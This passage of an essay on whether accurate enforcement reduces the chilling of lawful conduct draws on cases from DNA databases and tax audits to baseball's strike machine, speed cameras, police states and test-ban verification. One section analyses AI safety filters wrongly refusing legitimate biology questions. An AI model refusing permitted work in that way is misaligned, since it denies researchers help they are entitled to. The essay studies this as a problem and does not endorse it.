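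Becker's argument for rare, severe punishment assumes that people treat a 1% chance of a large fine much like a 50% chance of a small one. Laboratory evidence gives some reason to doubt this. In Baumann and Friehe's experiment, potential violators responded strongly to the expected probability of punishment but not to the size of the sanction. Sousa (2010) found that sanctions failed to sustain cooperation in a public-goods game when enforcement was unlikely.

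DNA databases provide a test outside the laboratory, because they make offenders easier to identify without changing the sentence for any crime. But their effect on crime is hard to measure, because researchers usually see only convictions, and a database can change both the number of crimes and the share that lead to conviction. Suppose a group of former offenders commits 100 crimes a year, 30 of which lead to conviction. If adding them to the database cuts their crimes to 70 and raises the share that lead to conviction to 40%, there will be 28 convictions, a fall of only 7% when crime has fallen by 30%.

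The economist Jennifer Doleac (2012) met this problem in a study of American databases. In an early draft, registered violent offenders were more likely than similar unregistered ones to return to prison, which she took to mean that the higher chance of capture outweighed the deterrent effect. In a later version, she found the opposite effect and argued that her results understated deterrence, for the reason in the example. Both versions point to less crime overall, but the reversal shows how sensitive the results for individual offenders are to the data and method.

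Better evidence comes from Denmark, where a reform raised an offender's average chance of being registered in the national DNA database from 4% to almost 40%, according to passages of the Danish study quoted in *Economics or esoterics?* (2021). Anker, Doleac and Landersø, in *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders*, used the reform to separate the deterrent effect of registration from its effect on detection. Registration reduced reoffending over the following year by up to 42%. They estimated that raising the probability of detection by 1% reduced crime by more than 2%.

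If that estimate is right, better detection can reduce the total amount of punishment. Suppose crime falls by 2% for each 1% rise in detection, and the police become 10% more likely to solve any given crime. With sentences unchanged, crime would fall by about 17% and the number of punished crimes by about 9%. The estimate applies only to people the police had already charged, and nobody knows whether it would hold as detection approached certainty.

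The Danish researchers also found that registered offenders became more likely to find work, enrol in education and live in a stable family. Deterrence evidently helped many of them, but these results are averages and don't isolate registered people who would never have offended again. The study did not measure whether such people avoided a protest or a friend's flat for fear of leaving DNA where a crime might later happen.

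In *DNA Databases Deter Crime*, Doleac argues that the databases intrude very little on privacy, because a profile is just a string of numbers that identifies a person and contains no sensitive genetic information. On this description, a DNA database is close to a narrow monitor, since it can connect a person to a crime scene without recording where the person went the rest of the year. It would become less narrow if officials kept the original samples and tested them for something else.

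### Income the tax office already knows

In Denmark, employers, banks and other institutions report most personal income directly to the tax authority. Kleven and colleagues, in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half. A year later, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

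The audits found almost no evasion on income that third parties had reported, but a great deal on income that taxpayers reported themselves. This comparison alone can't prove that third-party reporting stops evasion, since people who want to cheat may choose work that pays in cash. But the randomized part of the experiment also supports that conclusion. Past audits and threatening letters led people to declare more self-reported income but had no effect on income that third parties reported, where the authority already knew the right figure and there was very little evasion left to deter.

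Third-party reporting achieved this without harsh penalties for ordinary wage earners. It can also make honest filing easier, because the Danish tax authority uses the reports to fill in much of the return in advance. A wage earner who once worried about making an innocent mistake may now only need to check some figures. This is the closest the field evidence comes to showing an accurate authority reducing the burden on people who obey, but Kleven and colleagues were studying evasion and did not estimate that benefit.

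These studies also did not measure what people gave up to keep information from the authority. Someone might turn down a legal but embarrassing job because the employer would report it, or forgo a legitimate deduction for fear of an audit.

### Swift, certain and mild sanctions

The HOPE programme (Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement) tried to replace occasional severe punishment with punishment that was nearly certain. Under ordinary probation, people could often fail several drug tests before a judge sent them to prison for years. Under HOPE, a judge warned them that every violation would bring an immediate stay in jail, usually for a few days.

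*Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (Hawken and Kleiman, 2009) reports a randomised trial of the HOPE programme with 493 probationers in Honolulu. After a year, police had arrested 21% of the HOPE group for new crimes, compared with 47% of the comparison group. The HOPE group failed 13% of their drug tests, compared with 46%, and judges sentenced them to about half as much prison time. HOPE reduced both violations and severe penalties, as the favourable models predict when detection becomes more certain.

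*Outcome Findings from the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* (Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial of programmes modelled on HOPE, with more than 1,500 probationers in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. The programmes did not significantly reduce arrests compared with ordinary probation. This larger trial is a better guide than HOPE's earlier success to what such a programme would do in a new place.

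HOPE makes it nearly certain that a court will learn of a failed drug test or a missed appointment, but it does not make burglaries easier to solve. The programme can therefore reduce burglaries only indirectly, for example by getting people off drugs. The disappointing arrest figures are stronger evidence against that indirect effect than against the idea that people avoid acts for which punishment is almost certain. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*, Doleac described a wider body of research in which the likelihood of capture deters people more than harsher punishment does.

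HOPE's certainty of punishment also required close monitoring. Probationers in Honolulu had to phone a hotline every weekday morning to find out whether they would be tested for drugs that day. Those who never used drugs still had to call and might have to leave work for a test, though tests became less frequent with good behaviour. For them, the programme lowered the risk of a long sentence but took up part of every working day.

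If people respond more to the probability of punishment than to its size, harsh penalties may discourage lawful activity less than the models predict. A virologist with a one-in-a-million chance of a wrongful life sentence might ignore the risk. But the evidence comes mostly from people tempted to offend, and a careful professional with a career to lose might react very differently.

### Measuring what people give up

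To study the shadow, researchers would need to offer people something permitted that they could decline. A small change to the theft game would let participants choose between a dull task that pays 5 euros and a better one that pays 8, but in which the court sometimes mistakes honest workers for thieves and fines them 20. At an error rate of 10%, the better task is still worth 6 euros on average. Anyone who takes the dull task has probably given up something permitted out of caution, though researchers would need a version with no errors to measure how many people simply prefer the dull task. They could then lower the error rate in steps and see how many more people choose the better task.

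Experiments could also separate causes that usually change together. One group might face a more accurate court with the same surveillance, and another might face more surveillance with the same accuracy. A third might learn that the court could ban the better task halfway through, after they had spent time learning it. If people avoided the task mainly in the third group, making the court more accurate would not address the main reason they avoided it.

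For conduct that varies by degree, researchers should measure how far people stay within the legal limit as well as how often they exceed it. Random tax audits already offer a way to do this. Auditors can look for overpayment as well as underpayment, then ask whether people overpaid because they were confused or because they deliberately left a legitimate deduction unclaimed.

Before an authority introduced a new screening system for biology, laboratories could list the projects they were considering. The authority could then introduce the system in different regions at randomly chosen times. Researchers would compare which projects were abandoned in regions with and without screening, and outside experts who didn't know which regions had it could judge the value of those projects. But anyone with the list would know what biologists were thinking of doing, so it would have to be kept from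 the authority, and some biologists might still leave off their most sensitive ideas.

These studies would be hard to extend to a superintelligent enforcer. The Milan students could earn at most 20 euros, and nobody has tested how people behave when a court with a known error rate can end their careers. The laboratory studies include perfect accuracy, but they mostly compare it with error rates of 10% or more. If one decision in a million led to a wrongful accusation, an experiment in which 10,000 people each made 50 decisions would probably include no wrongful accusations, so participants could respond only to the error rate the researchers had told them. They have little reason to doubt that rate in a laboratory, but an enforcer would have to persuade people that its stated error rate was true.

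## Automated enforcement already in use

Major League Baseball faced this problem of trust when it introduced a machine that judges pitches. The Automated Ball-Strike System (ABS) entered regular-season games in 2026 after seven years of trials. The league could try several versions and see how people reacted because the rule is clear and little is at stake in a game. Speed cameras, social media moderation and the safety filters on AI systems also enforce rules automatically, and they affect many more people.

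### A clear rule that was hard to automate

When a batter lets a pitch go by, an umpire decides whether it passed through the strike zone, an invisible box above a plate on the ground. A pitch that touches any part of the box is a strike, which counts against the batter, and a pitch that misses it is a ball, which counts against the pitcher. The rulebook defines the box exactly. It is as wide as the plate and extends from just below the batter's kneecap to midway between the shoulders and the top of the trousers, measured as the batter prepares to swing.

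The machine enforces a different strike zone from the one in the rulebook. *Inside Baseball* recounts that the league began in 2019 with the rulebook's three-dimensional box, and players complained about curveballs. These pitches drop steeply as they cross the plate, so one can clip the bottom of the box at the front and be well below it a few inches later. Under the rulebook that pitch is a strike, but umpires usually called it a ball. They told officials that players would be furious if such pitches became strikes and that nobody would believe in the system. The league replaced the box with a flat rectangle at the front of the plate, and later moved the rectangle to the middle, where these curveballs have already dropped too low.

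The league also gave up measuring the batter's stance, because its cameras couldn't do so reliably. The strike zone runs from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's standing height. In trials, the top ranged from 51% to 56%. Officials wanted a size that would lead batters to hit more pitches, since fans like action, but a smaller zone that reduced strikeouts also produced more walks (a batter walks to first base after four balls). They settled on a zone slightly smaller than the one umpires had been calling.

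Umpires had long departed from the rulebook without needing anyone's approval. A machine needs a number for every edge, so the league had to decide which of these departures to keep, and it published its decision. The designers of an enforcer would face similar choices. Suppose inspectors had always ignored a few old samples of a banned virus at the back of a vaccine laboratory's freezer. The designers would have to either write an exemption for the samples or start treating the laboratory as a violator.

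These choices also complicate any claim about accuracy. The machine is very precise when measured against its own rectangle, with a median error of 0.17 inches according to league officials, but it consistently gets some curveballs wrong under the rulebook. *Inside Baseball* concludes that the technology has become the rule and that researchers should study how people experience it as well as how closely it follows the rulebook.

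Fans also trusted the machine because the scoreboard shows a ten-second animation of the pitch and the zone after each appeal. One fan cited the animation when describing the system as "99% accurate". But the animation uses the machine's own measurements, so it would look just as convincing if they were wrong. An enforcer could likewise win trust by explaining its verdicts clearly, even if the verdicts were wrong.

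### Why players wanted the machine only on appeal

MLB tested full automation, in which the machine called every pitch, and a challenge system, in which umpires made the calls and players could appeal to the machine. In a 2024 league survey, 54% of players and coaches preferred challenges, 38% preferred umpires alone, and only 8% wanted full automation, compared with 23% of fans. In the announcement of the challenge system by MLB (2025), commissioner Rob Manfred called the players' strong preference a key factor in the final design. The committee that approved it had eleven members: six team owners, four active players and an umpire.

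Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the machine upholds the umpire's call. The pitcher, catcher or batter must appeal immediately, without help. In the first full season, players made 10,557 challenges, or 4.35 a game, and won 54% of them, according to the Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). Catchers won 59%, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. Players choose which calls to challenge, so these figures do not measure how often umpires are wrong overall.

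Even with challenges, most of umpires' wrong calls still stand. In spring training in 2025, players challenged 2.6% of calls and won 52% of those challenges, so the machine corrected about 1.4% of all calls. Umpires got about 7% of calls wrong early that season, judging by the accuracy figures in FanGraphs' *Strike Zone Update Part 2*. The two figures come from different games and slightly different zones, but together they suggest challenges correct about one mistake in five.

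Players had professional reasons to keep some umpiring mistakes. A good catcher can make a ball look like a strike by subtly moving his glove as he catches it. Many in baseball regard this skill, called framing, as an art. It is valuable only if umpires are fallible, so it would disappear under full automation. Deciding when to challenge a call has become another skill.

The survey is some evidence that people may prefer imperfect enforcement even when more accurate enforcement is available. But a baseball player gains from some mistakes and loses from others over thousands of pitches, so he can expect them to roughly even out. A virologist falsely accused of building a weapon can't expect later mistakes to make up for it. Most players also wanted a remedy for mistakes that mattered to them, but they didn't want the machine to judge everything.

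A similar appeal system might suit an enforcer that relied on human inspectors. Scientists could ask the machine to review an inspector's finding, and only those who repeatedly appealed without good reason would lose the right to appeal. The machine would examine far fewer people than if it judged everyone. However, this would work only for violations that inspectors had noticed, because people running a hidden weapons project wouldn't appeal.

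### How better measurement changed the umpires

Umpires became stricter with pitchers even before the machine arrived. When grading umpires, the league had forgiven mistakes on pitches up to two inches outside the zone, but in 2025 it reduced this buffer to three-quarters of an inch on either side of the edge. The strike zone stayed the same, but FanGraphs found that umpires called only 42.7% of borderline pitches strikes in the first weeks of the season, the lowest share on record, although 44.9% of those pitches had hit the zone, the highest share in ten years. Overall accuracy hardly changed, rising from 92.53% to 92.63%, because umpires got better at recognising balls and worse at recognising strikes.

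The strike zone shrank again in 2026. For a batter six feet tall, the area in which umpires usually called strikes fell from about 454 square inches to 439, according to FanGraphs' *The Strike Zone Is Shrinking. Here’s How*, which compared the two seasons up to 25 April. Overturned calls explain almost none of the drop, because restoring every umpire's original decision gave nearly the same result. Umpires had evidently changed how they called unchallenged pitches, but the new definition of the zone and the threat of public correction arrived together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

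Umpires also used to be more lenient to batters with two strikes, calling a smaller zone when one more strike would put them out. That difference narrowed in 2026, when the zone shrank by about 8% for batters with no strikes but by only 1% for those with two. The samples are small, and FanGraphs is confident that the effect exists but unsure of its size.

An accurate machine can therefore influence many more decisions than it reviews. If a global enforcer audited 1% of the decisions of national biosafety inspectors, the inspectors might start following its standards in the other 99%. This would help if they had been careless, but they might also apply the standards mechanically and drop allowances that made sense in a particular laboratory.

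Greater accuracy may also have made calls somewhat less predictable. China Daily's *Seeing things differently* (2026) quotes the veteran pitcher Justin Verlander, who argued before the 2026 season that umpires would have to call a "theoretical zone" instead of their own, which they probably called much more consistently. A pitcher who knows that an umpire always calls strikes slightly outside the plate can adjust. By the logic of Calfee and Craswell's model, a biased but consistent judge may cause less excess caution than one who is still learning a better rule. Verlander was giving an opinion, though, and nobody has measured whether pitchers found the new zone harder to predict.

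Players adapted as well. TSN's *What we've learned so far about ABS* reports that early in the 2026 season, batters walked in 9.4% of their turns, up one percentage point from the year before, and the run value of the best catchers' framing fell by nearly 20%. Batters also swung at slightly fewer pitches, 46.9%, down from 47.8%. This could mean the shadow is shrinking. A batter who fears a wrong call may swing at a bad pitch he would rather leave, and the right to appeal makes it safer to leave it. But batters also swung less at pitches inside the zone, and swing rates had been rising for several years, so the fall may be partly a return to normal.

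### Speed cameras and stated tolerances

A speed limit is an even simpler rule, but many authorities set their cameras to ignore small violations. Hatton (2025), in *Guidance on the Enforcement and Disposal of Speeding Offences (2025)*, sets out recommended thresholds for British police:

| Speed limit (mph) | Limit plus device tolerance | Course or fixed penalty from | Court summons from |
|---|---|---|---|
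| 20 | 22 | 24 | 35 |
| 30 | 32 | 35 | 50 |
| 50 | 52 | 57 | 76 |
| 70 | 73 | 79 | 96 |

Only part of the margin allows for measurement error. An approved device may overstate a car's speed by up to 2 mph, or by 3% at speeds above 66 mph, so a driver doing exactly 30 could register 32. Ignoring readings up to 32 therefore protects people who obeyed a 30 mph limit. A driver who registers 34 must have broken the limit, but the police normally let that driver off too. Perfect cameras would remove the reason for ignoring a reading of 32, but not the reason for ignoring 34.

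Hatton defends the thresholds as consistent and transparent, and says they allow for some deviation from the limit. The guidance also describes a problem with cameras, which detect most speeding offences but take no account of mitigating circumstances. An officer can treat a driver on a clear, well-lit road more gently than one passing a school at the end of the day. A fixed tolerance replaces some of the officer's leniency, but it gives both drivers the same allowance.

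Police forces have offered other reasons for tolerating some speeding. London's Metropolitan Police once allowed drivers 10% plus 3 mph over the limit and called this a proportionate response to heavy traffic, according to Road Safety GB's *FOI request reveals tolerance of UK speed cameras*. Edmund King, president of the AA, a motoring organisation, argued that strict enforcement could make drivers watch the speedometer instead of the road. This distraction would be part of the shadow, and it might make careful drivers more dangerous.

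Hatton acknowledges that publishing the tolerance has created a "pseudo speed limit", since many drivers know they are unlikely to face action below 35 in a 30 zone. Some forces have kept their thresholds secret for this reason. Greater Manchester Police refused to disclose its own, saying that motorists might think they could speed without being caught. But secrecy also removes much of the benefit to cautious drivers, because a driver who doesn't know about a tolerance still has a reason to stay well below the limit. In the containment example, the laboratory stopped taking excess care because the enforcer had announced its tolerance.

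Even an announced tolerance can change. Auto Express' *UK speed camera tolerances* reported that London later reduced its allowance from 10% plus 3 mph to 10% plus 2 mph. The Metropolitan Police reserve the right to vary it at any time. Losing 1 mph matters little to a driver, but a similar change could be ruinous for a biologist who had built a laboratory around a tolerance. An enforcer would therefore need to give long notice of changes or write its tolerances into the mandate.

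New York City's tolerance has a firmer basis because it is written into state law. *Owner liability for failure of operator to comply* (New York State Senate, 2025) allows cameras near schools to trigger a penalty only when a car exceeds the limit by more than 10 mph. The law gives no reason for the margin. It caps the basic penalty at $50, keeps it off the driver's record and bars insurers from using it. A penalty this small would give few drivers reason to stay well below the speed that triggers it.

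The same law is meant to keep the cameras' monitoring narrow. The city must, as far as practicable, avoid images that identify the driver, the passengers or the contents of the car. It can use the images only to decide liability for speeding, and must destroy them within a year or when the case ends, whichever is later. But courts can order the city to hand them over for criminal investigations. The programme lapses in July 2030 unless legislators renew it. A global enforcer could also have an expiry date, but a superintelligent one would have to be willing, or compelled, to stop.

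Some Australian authorities are stricter. New South Wales has no official 10% tolerance, and about 60% of the speeding fines issued there in the 2025–26 financial year were for exceeding the limit by 10 km/h (about 6 mph) or less, according to NRMA's *Is there a 10 percent tolerance on speed limits*. A New York camera would not trigger a penalty at those speeds. The Victorian Government's *Frequently asked questions about road safety cameras* says that driving even 5 km/h over the limit makes a crash more likely and injuries worse.

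Authorities with similar technology enforce similar rules very differently. Accurate cameras make both strict and lenient enforcement possible, so each authority still has to decide how strict to be. The public can also compare one authority with another, which they could not do with a single global enforcer. Kolt warns that advanced AI could make legal doctrine itself more centralised and brittle.

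### Mistaken removals at Meta

Software that moderates speech has to judge meaning, which is much harder than measuring speed. In January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that its systems had been removing too much. In December 2024, it had taken down millions of items a day, less than 1% of everything people posted, and it estimated that one or two in every ten of these removals might have been mistakes.

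Meta responded by requiring its software to have much higher confidence before removing a post. It also stopped searching automatically for less serious violations and waited for users to report them. Automatic searches continued for terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and other serious violations. In terms of the earlier models, Meta accepted more slack on minor offences to reduce false positives, without needing a better test.

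In its report on the first quarter of 2025, Meta said that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half. Harmful content rose slightly in some categories. Bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of views on Facebook to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed part of the increase to more people sharing such content. It had also relaxed some of its rules in January, so some posts that had been violations no longer counted, and the figures don't isolate the effect of the new threshold.

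Nor do they show whether people spoke more freely, since a count of mistaken removals leaves out the posts that people never wrote.

Meta could accept this tradeoff because most of the extra violations did limited harm. An enforcer guarding against plagues could also raise its threshold for minor safety rules, but raising it for the weapons themselves might let one through.

### Wrongful refusals by AI systems

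The closest existing parallel to the virologist's problem is the filters AI companies use to block help with biological weapons, which may also refuse harmless questions about vaccines. In early 2025, Anthropic published tests of filters called constitutional classifiers, which it trains on written descriptions of permitted and forbidden content. The filters increased refusals in a sample of real conversations by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that a newer version refused 0.05% of real traffic.

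The improvement led to fewer refusals, but Anthropic also applied the filters more widely. When it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it said that it had cut false positives tenfold since first describing the filters. It also gave that model the stronger protections, which the previous model in the same line had lacked. The models of evidence thresholds would predict this wider use, because a more accurate test reduces the downside of testing more people.

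A low average refusal rate can also hide frequent refusals for a few people. Suppose one request in 200 concerns biology and all the refusals fall on those requests. An overall refusal rate of 0.05% would then mean that the filter refused 10% of requests about biology. A virologist might be refused every day while a novelist never was. To measure the shadow, companies would need to publish refusal rates for legitimate work in each sensitive field and ask researchers which questions they have stopped asking.

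If one company's filter blocks a virologist's request, she can still consult a colleague, read a journal or try another company's model, so the refusal delays her work but doesn't close her laboratory. Companies also lose customers if their filters are too strict, so they have a commercial reason to correct mistakes. A global enforcer would have no competitors, and a biologist it wrongly stopped would have no alternative.

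## Case histories of well-informed police states and verified treaties

Secret police forces have also operated without competitors, and the people they wrongly accused often had nobody to appeal to. Some forces knew far more than others about the people they policed, so their histories offer evidence on whether better-informed enforcers punish less. The history of arms control bears on whether an accurate monitor has to see everything.

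### Collective punishment in Iraq

Saddam Hussein's regime knew some Iraqi communities much better than others. *State of Repression* (Blaydes, 2018) uses captured archives of the ruling Ba'th Party to study how this affected repression. The regime had more difficulty watching communities that were far from its core supporters or spoke a different language, and it was more likely to punish them as a group. In communities it could watch closely, it punished individuals.

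Armies that use collective punishment produce false positives on purpose. If 20 people in a village of 1,000 help rebels and the army punishes the whole village, 98% of the people it punishes are innocent. If the army could identify the 20, it might spare the rest.

But the people it spared would not necessarily feel free. Blaydes argues that close monitoring left communities atomised and distrustful, while collective punishment pushed people together because they saw they would share the same fate. According to Stanford News' *Stanford political scientist explores how Iraqi citizens used rumors as resistance*, the regime made it a crime to spread rumours, and small indiscretions could lead to prison or, in some cases, execution. Passing on a rumour became a way to show that you trusted someone.

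It is hard to separate the effect of poor information from the effects of hostility and lack of money. The communities that the regime struggled to watch included Kurds who had fought it for years, and it might have treated them brutally however much it knew. Stanford CDDRL's *State of Repression*, a summary of the book, mentions costly shocks from oil prices and the war with Iran. A government short of money has less to spend on informers and on buying support, and either shortfall could make it more violent.

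### How Taiwan's police came to kill fewer people

Taiwan's government became less violent as it learned more about the population. Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists took over the island in 1945 and retreated there in 1949, after losing the Chinese civil war. Greitens (2013), in *Coercive Institutions and State Violence Under Authoritarianism*, quotes an American diplomatic report that the secret police arrested some 15,000 people for political reasons in 1949 and 23,000 more by August 1950. The two figures together equal about one person in 200.

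Chiang then had his son, Chiang Ching-kuo, rebuild the security agencies. The younger Chiang brought rival agencies under central coordination and recruited informers throughout society. By 1979, one agency alone had about 80,000 informers, or one for every 132 adults. The government moved from mass arrests to individual ones, and prison sentences largely replaced executions. In the last two decades of authoritarian rule, it executed almost nobody.

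The change involved financial incentives as well as better information. Under rules from 1950, an informer received 30% of a convicted spy's confiscated property, and another 35% went towards rewarding the people who handled the case. Officers invented cases to collect the money, including one against 130 people. The government later sent all confiscated property to the treasury and paid smaller rewards. This weakened the incentive to accuse innocent people, although it gave the police no new information.

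Control over daily life did not loosen in the same way. Each person had to have at least two associates, who could go to prison for up to seven years if that person turned out to be a spy. On release, political prisoners needed two neighbours to vouch for them and send the police weekly reports. By 1967, a central office held nearly 140,000 files. The popular saying that "everyone has a police headquarters in their hearts" describes the shadow well.

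The government could also be precise about whom it punished. Lei Chen ran a magazine that criticised Chiang's repeated terms as president, and in 1960 he was helping to organise an opposition party. Several intelligence agencies watched him for months. Chiang took a close interest in the timing of the arrest, ordered officials to treat the matter as a spying case, and decided the sentence himself. Lei served ten years. The police had correctly identified him and knew what he was doing, but the charge was false, and better surveillance would not have corrected it.

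In *Dictators and their Secret Police*, Greitens contrasts Taiwan with the Philippines under Ferdinand Marcos, who declared martial law in 1972. Marcos feared a coup more than a popular uprising, so he kept his security forces divided and drew them from a narrow part of society. They gathered poor intelligence and had reasons to use violence. Records from a church organisation show that political arrests, disappearances and killings increased between 1975 and his fall in 1986. Greitens also reports that East Germany had one security officer for every 166 people, while Saddam Hussein's Iraq had one for every 5,090.

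But Taiwan's government had other reasons to become less violent. It had already killed, jailed or frightened many of its opponents, redistributed land to reduce discontent, and allowed local elections. Greitens replies that violence didn't rise again when protests grew in the 1970s and 1980s, as it should have if it had simply followed the level of threat. American pressure is also a poor explanation for the drop in the 1950s, because serious pressure over human rights resumed only in the 1970s.

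Feaver, Brooks and colleagues (2019) raise further doubts in a roundtable on *Dictators and Their Secret Police*. Risa Brooks suggests that a ruler who has found a good way to control his forces may stop fearing coups, so the way he organised those forces could be a cause of his fears as well as a result. Joseph Wright notes that almost all of the cases became democracies peacefully, unlike most dictatorships.

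### The lasting cost of Stasi informers

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, preferred quiet surveillance to open violence. In the 1980s it had about 85,000 employees and 142,000 informers, who kept their ordinary jobs and reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. People it suspected of disloyalty might lose a university place or a promotion. The Stasi regularly punished their relatives too, although it usually knew exactly who the dissident was. Good information therefore doesn't always end collective punishment, because threatening families can be useful even to a police force that makes no mistakes.

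Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, estimated the lasting effects of Stasi informers on society after German reunification in 1990. The Stasi may have recruited more informers in places that were already different, so simply comparing heavily and lightly watched counties would have been misleading. Lichter and colleagues instead compared neighbouring counties on either side of a district border. These counties could be alike in most ways but have different numbers of informers, because each Stasi district office chose its own surveillance strategy while the central government made all the laws. To isolate the differences that came from the district office, the researchers used the average for the rest of each district.

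The average county had about 38 active informers for every 10,000 people. These are the estimated effects of adding about 14 more:

| Outcome after reunification | Effect |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | Lower by 0.1 standard deviations |
| Intention to vote | Lower by 4.5 percentage points |
| Share of time unemployed | Higher by 1.4 percentage points |
| Chance of becoming self-employed | Lower by 1.6 percentage points |
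| Monthly income of people in work | Lower by €84 |

Political arrests don't explain these effects. Counties with more informers did not have many more arrests, and the estimates barely changed when Lichter and colleagues controlled for arrests. Turnout in the 1990 elections was already lower in the heavily watched counties, before most people could read their Stasi files. Being watched, and knowing it, seems to have done lasting harm even where the police arrested few people.

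The result depends heavily on comparing neighbouring counties. In the raw data, people from heavily watched counties were slightly more likely to trust strangers, and they were less likely to do so only when compared with people from the paired county. Lichter and colleagues found no significant differences between the paired counties in the 1920s and 1930s on measures such as turnout, unemployment and religion.

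A machine might do less of this damage, since it would not give people reason to suspect their friends of spying. But it could still discourage them from taking part in politics. Rutgers (2022) summarises research by the political scientist Xu Xu, who found that both human and digital surveillance deter political participation in China. Xu adds that digital surveillance can expand quickly without much resistance because it feels less intrusive.

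### Arrests and welfare in China

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) examines what a dictator does with better information. A ruler who can't tell committed opponents from moderates with milder complaints may spend money on schools, welfare and farming for everyone, so that the moderates have less reason to join a protest. If surveillance identifies the committed opponents, the ruler can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. The moderates then lose their information rent, the public services they received because the ruler couldn't tell them apart from committed opponents.

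Xu tested the theory on about 3,000 Chinese counties, using the staggered rollout of the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system. The first phase linked population databases with identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations. About 40 prefectures, each containing several counties, had finished it by 2005, and the other 280 or so finished later. The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties, which joined in three waves. Xu compared changes over time in counties that had the system with those in counties that did not yet have it. Digital surveillance increased spending on police and courts, raised the number of political prisoners, and reduced welfare spending and other public services.

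Police and court budgets also pay for fighting ordinary crime, and the count of political prisoners, 4,531 detentions between 2006 and 2017, certainly misses some. Counties that expected trouble may have installed the system sooner. Xu found no link between past political arrests and the choice of pilot counties, and the results held after controlling for earlier levels of repression.

Facial recognition seems to help Chinese officials prevent protests. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2022), in *AI-tocracy*, found that local governments bought more of it after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. According to ScienceBlog, they used records of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts. But the cameras may not explain the fall in protests, because officials buy them when protests are at their height, and many protests would have died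 down anyway. Officials may also have sent more police or made concessions at the same time. Nor can we tell from a fall in protests how many people the cameras identified and how many stayed at home because they might be identified.

Some of this fear may wear off. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan argue that monitoring in China makes people follow everyday rules more closely, but that the effect weakens as they get used to being monitored and learn what happens to those who disobey. If they are right, an enforcer with a short list of prohibitions might at first deter people from many things it allowed, then from fewer as they discovered what it ignored.

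### More selective punishment without narrower control

The Iraqi and Taiwanese cases support the idea that information makes punishment more selective. Its effect on the total amount of punishment seems to depend on what the ruler would have done without it. In Taiwan, informers replaced mass arrests, so fewer people suffered, whereas in China, surveillance replaced public spending meant to keep people content, so arrests rose. Better prediction also had both effects in the models of precursor bans.

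There is much less evidence that knowing more led rulers to forbid less. Taiwan's police watched offices, schools and villages more closely as they killed fewer people, and the Stasi found ways to ruin careers without a trial. However, all of these rulers wanted to stay in power and treated organised opposition as an offence. Formal models of self-interested governments predict more preventive repression in such conditions. The cases therefore can't show what a well-informed enforcer would do if it cared only about stopping biological weapons. They are better evidence that accuracy won't turn an enforcer with other aims into one with that aim.

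The people these governments watched also could not refuse surveillance. A state negotiating an arms treaty can refuse inspection altogether, so monitoring usually has to be narrow enough for both sides to accept.

### Earthquakes and the test ban

In 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Tests in the atmosphere release radioactive debris that other countries can collect, but an underground test can look like an earthquake. In principle, the two can be told apart because an explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward in every direction, while an earthquake, in which rock slips along a fault, pushes outward in some directions and pulls inward in others. But when an event is small, background noise can hide the first movement of the ground.

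That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva and proposed a network of about 170 land stations and ten ships. They thought it could identify most underground explosions of 5 kilotons or more, and inspectors would visit the sites of signals that remained doubtful. They had data from only one fully contained underground explosion, the American Rainier test of 1957. When the United States held more underground tests that October, the signals were weaker than the experts had assumed, which meant that many more earthquakes could be mistaken for explosions of a given size. American scientists then calculated that a country could muffle a test by exploding the bomb in a huge underground cavity.

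The less reliable the instruments were, the more the Americans wanted to inspect sites themselves. At one stage they asked for about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory. Soviet leaders regarded inspections as a cover for spying and offered three. By early 1963, the Americans had come down to seven, but the two sides also disagreed about how much ground an inspection could cover and what inspectors could do there.

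The negotiators also tried changing the rule to suit the instruments. In 1960, the United States proposed banning only underground tests that produced a signal above magnitude 4.75, which monitors could identify more reliably. The treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and left underground testing legal. It needed no inspectors, because each side could check the other from outside its borders. But it allowed both countries to carry out hundreds more tests underground.

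This was the opposite of a precursor ban. The negotiators left a dangerous activity legal because they couldn't reliably detect it, and neither side could impose a broader ban on the other.

A comprehensive test ban faced political opposition as well as doubts about telling nuclear explosions from earthquakes. Weapons laboratories wanted to keep testing, and some American senators would have opposed almost any comprehensive ban. Seismologists later became much better at distinguishing the two, partly by comparing waves that travel through the earth with waves that travel along its surface. This made a narrower form of inspection possible, but it couldn't make governments want a ban. Countries did not conclude a comprehensive treaty until 1996, and it has not entered into force. The treaty provides for hundreds of monitoring stations, and for on-site inspections if 30 of the 51 members of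 its executive council agree. During an inspection, the host country may cover equipment unrelated to testing.

### Catching cheats without exposing secrets

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) offers a general explanation for failures of this kind. An agreement needs enough monitoring to assure each side that the other isn't cheating, but the same monitoring may reveal where a country keeps its weapons or how it could lose a war. If catching cheating requires more monitoring than a country can safely allow, the two sides can't reach an agreement, even if both would prefer to stop building weapons.

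Coe and Vaynman find this tradeoff in three periods: the competition between great powers before the Second World War, the Cold War, and the dispute over Iraq's weapons after the Gulf War of 1991. These periods account for almost 40% of all the world's arming over the past two centuries. In Iraq, United Nations inspectors had to visit security sites to look for hidden weapons, and American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. Iraq had obstructed the inspectors partly to hide information about its weapons, but its fear of spying was also justified.

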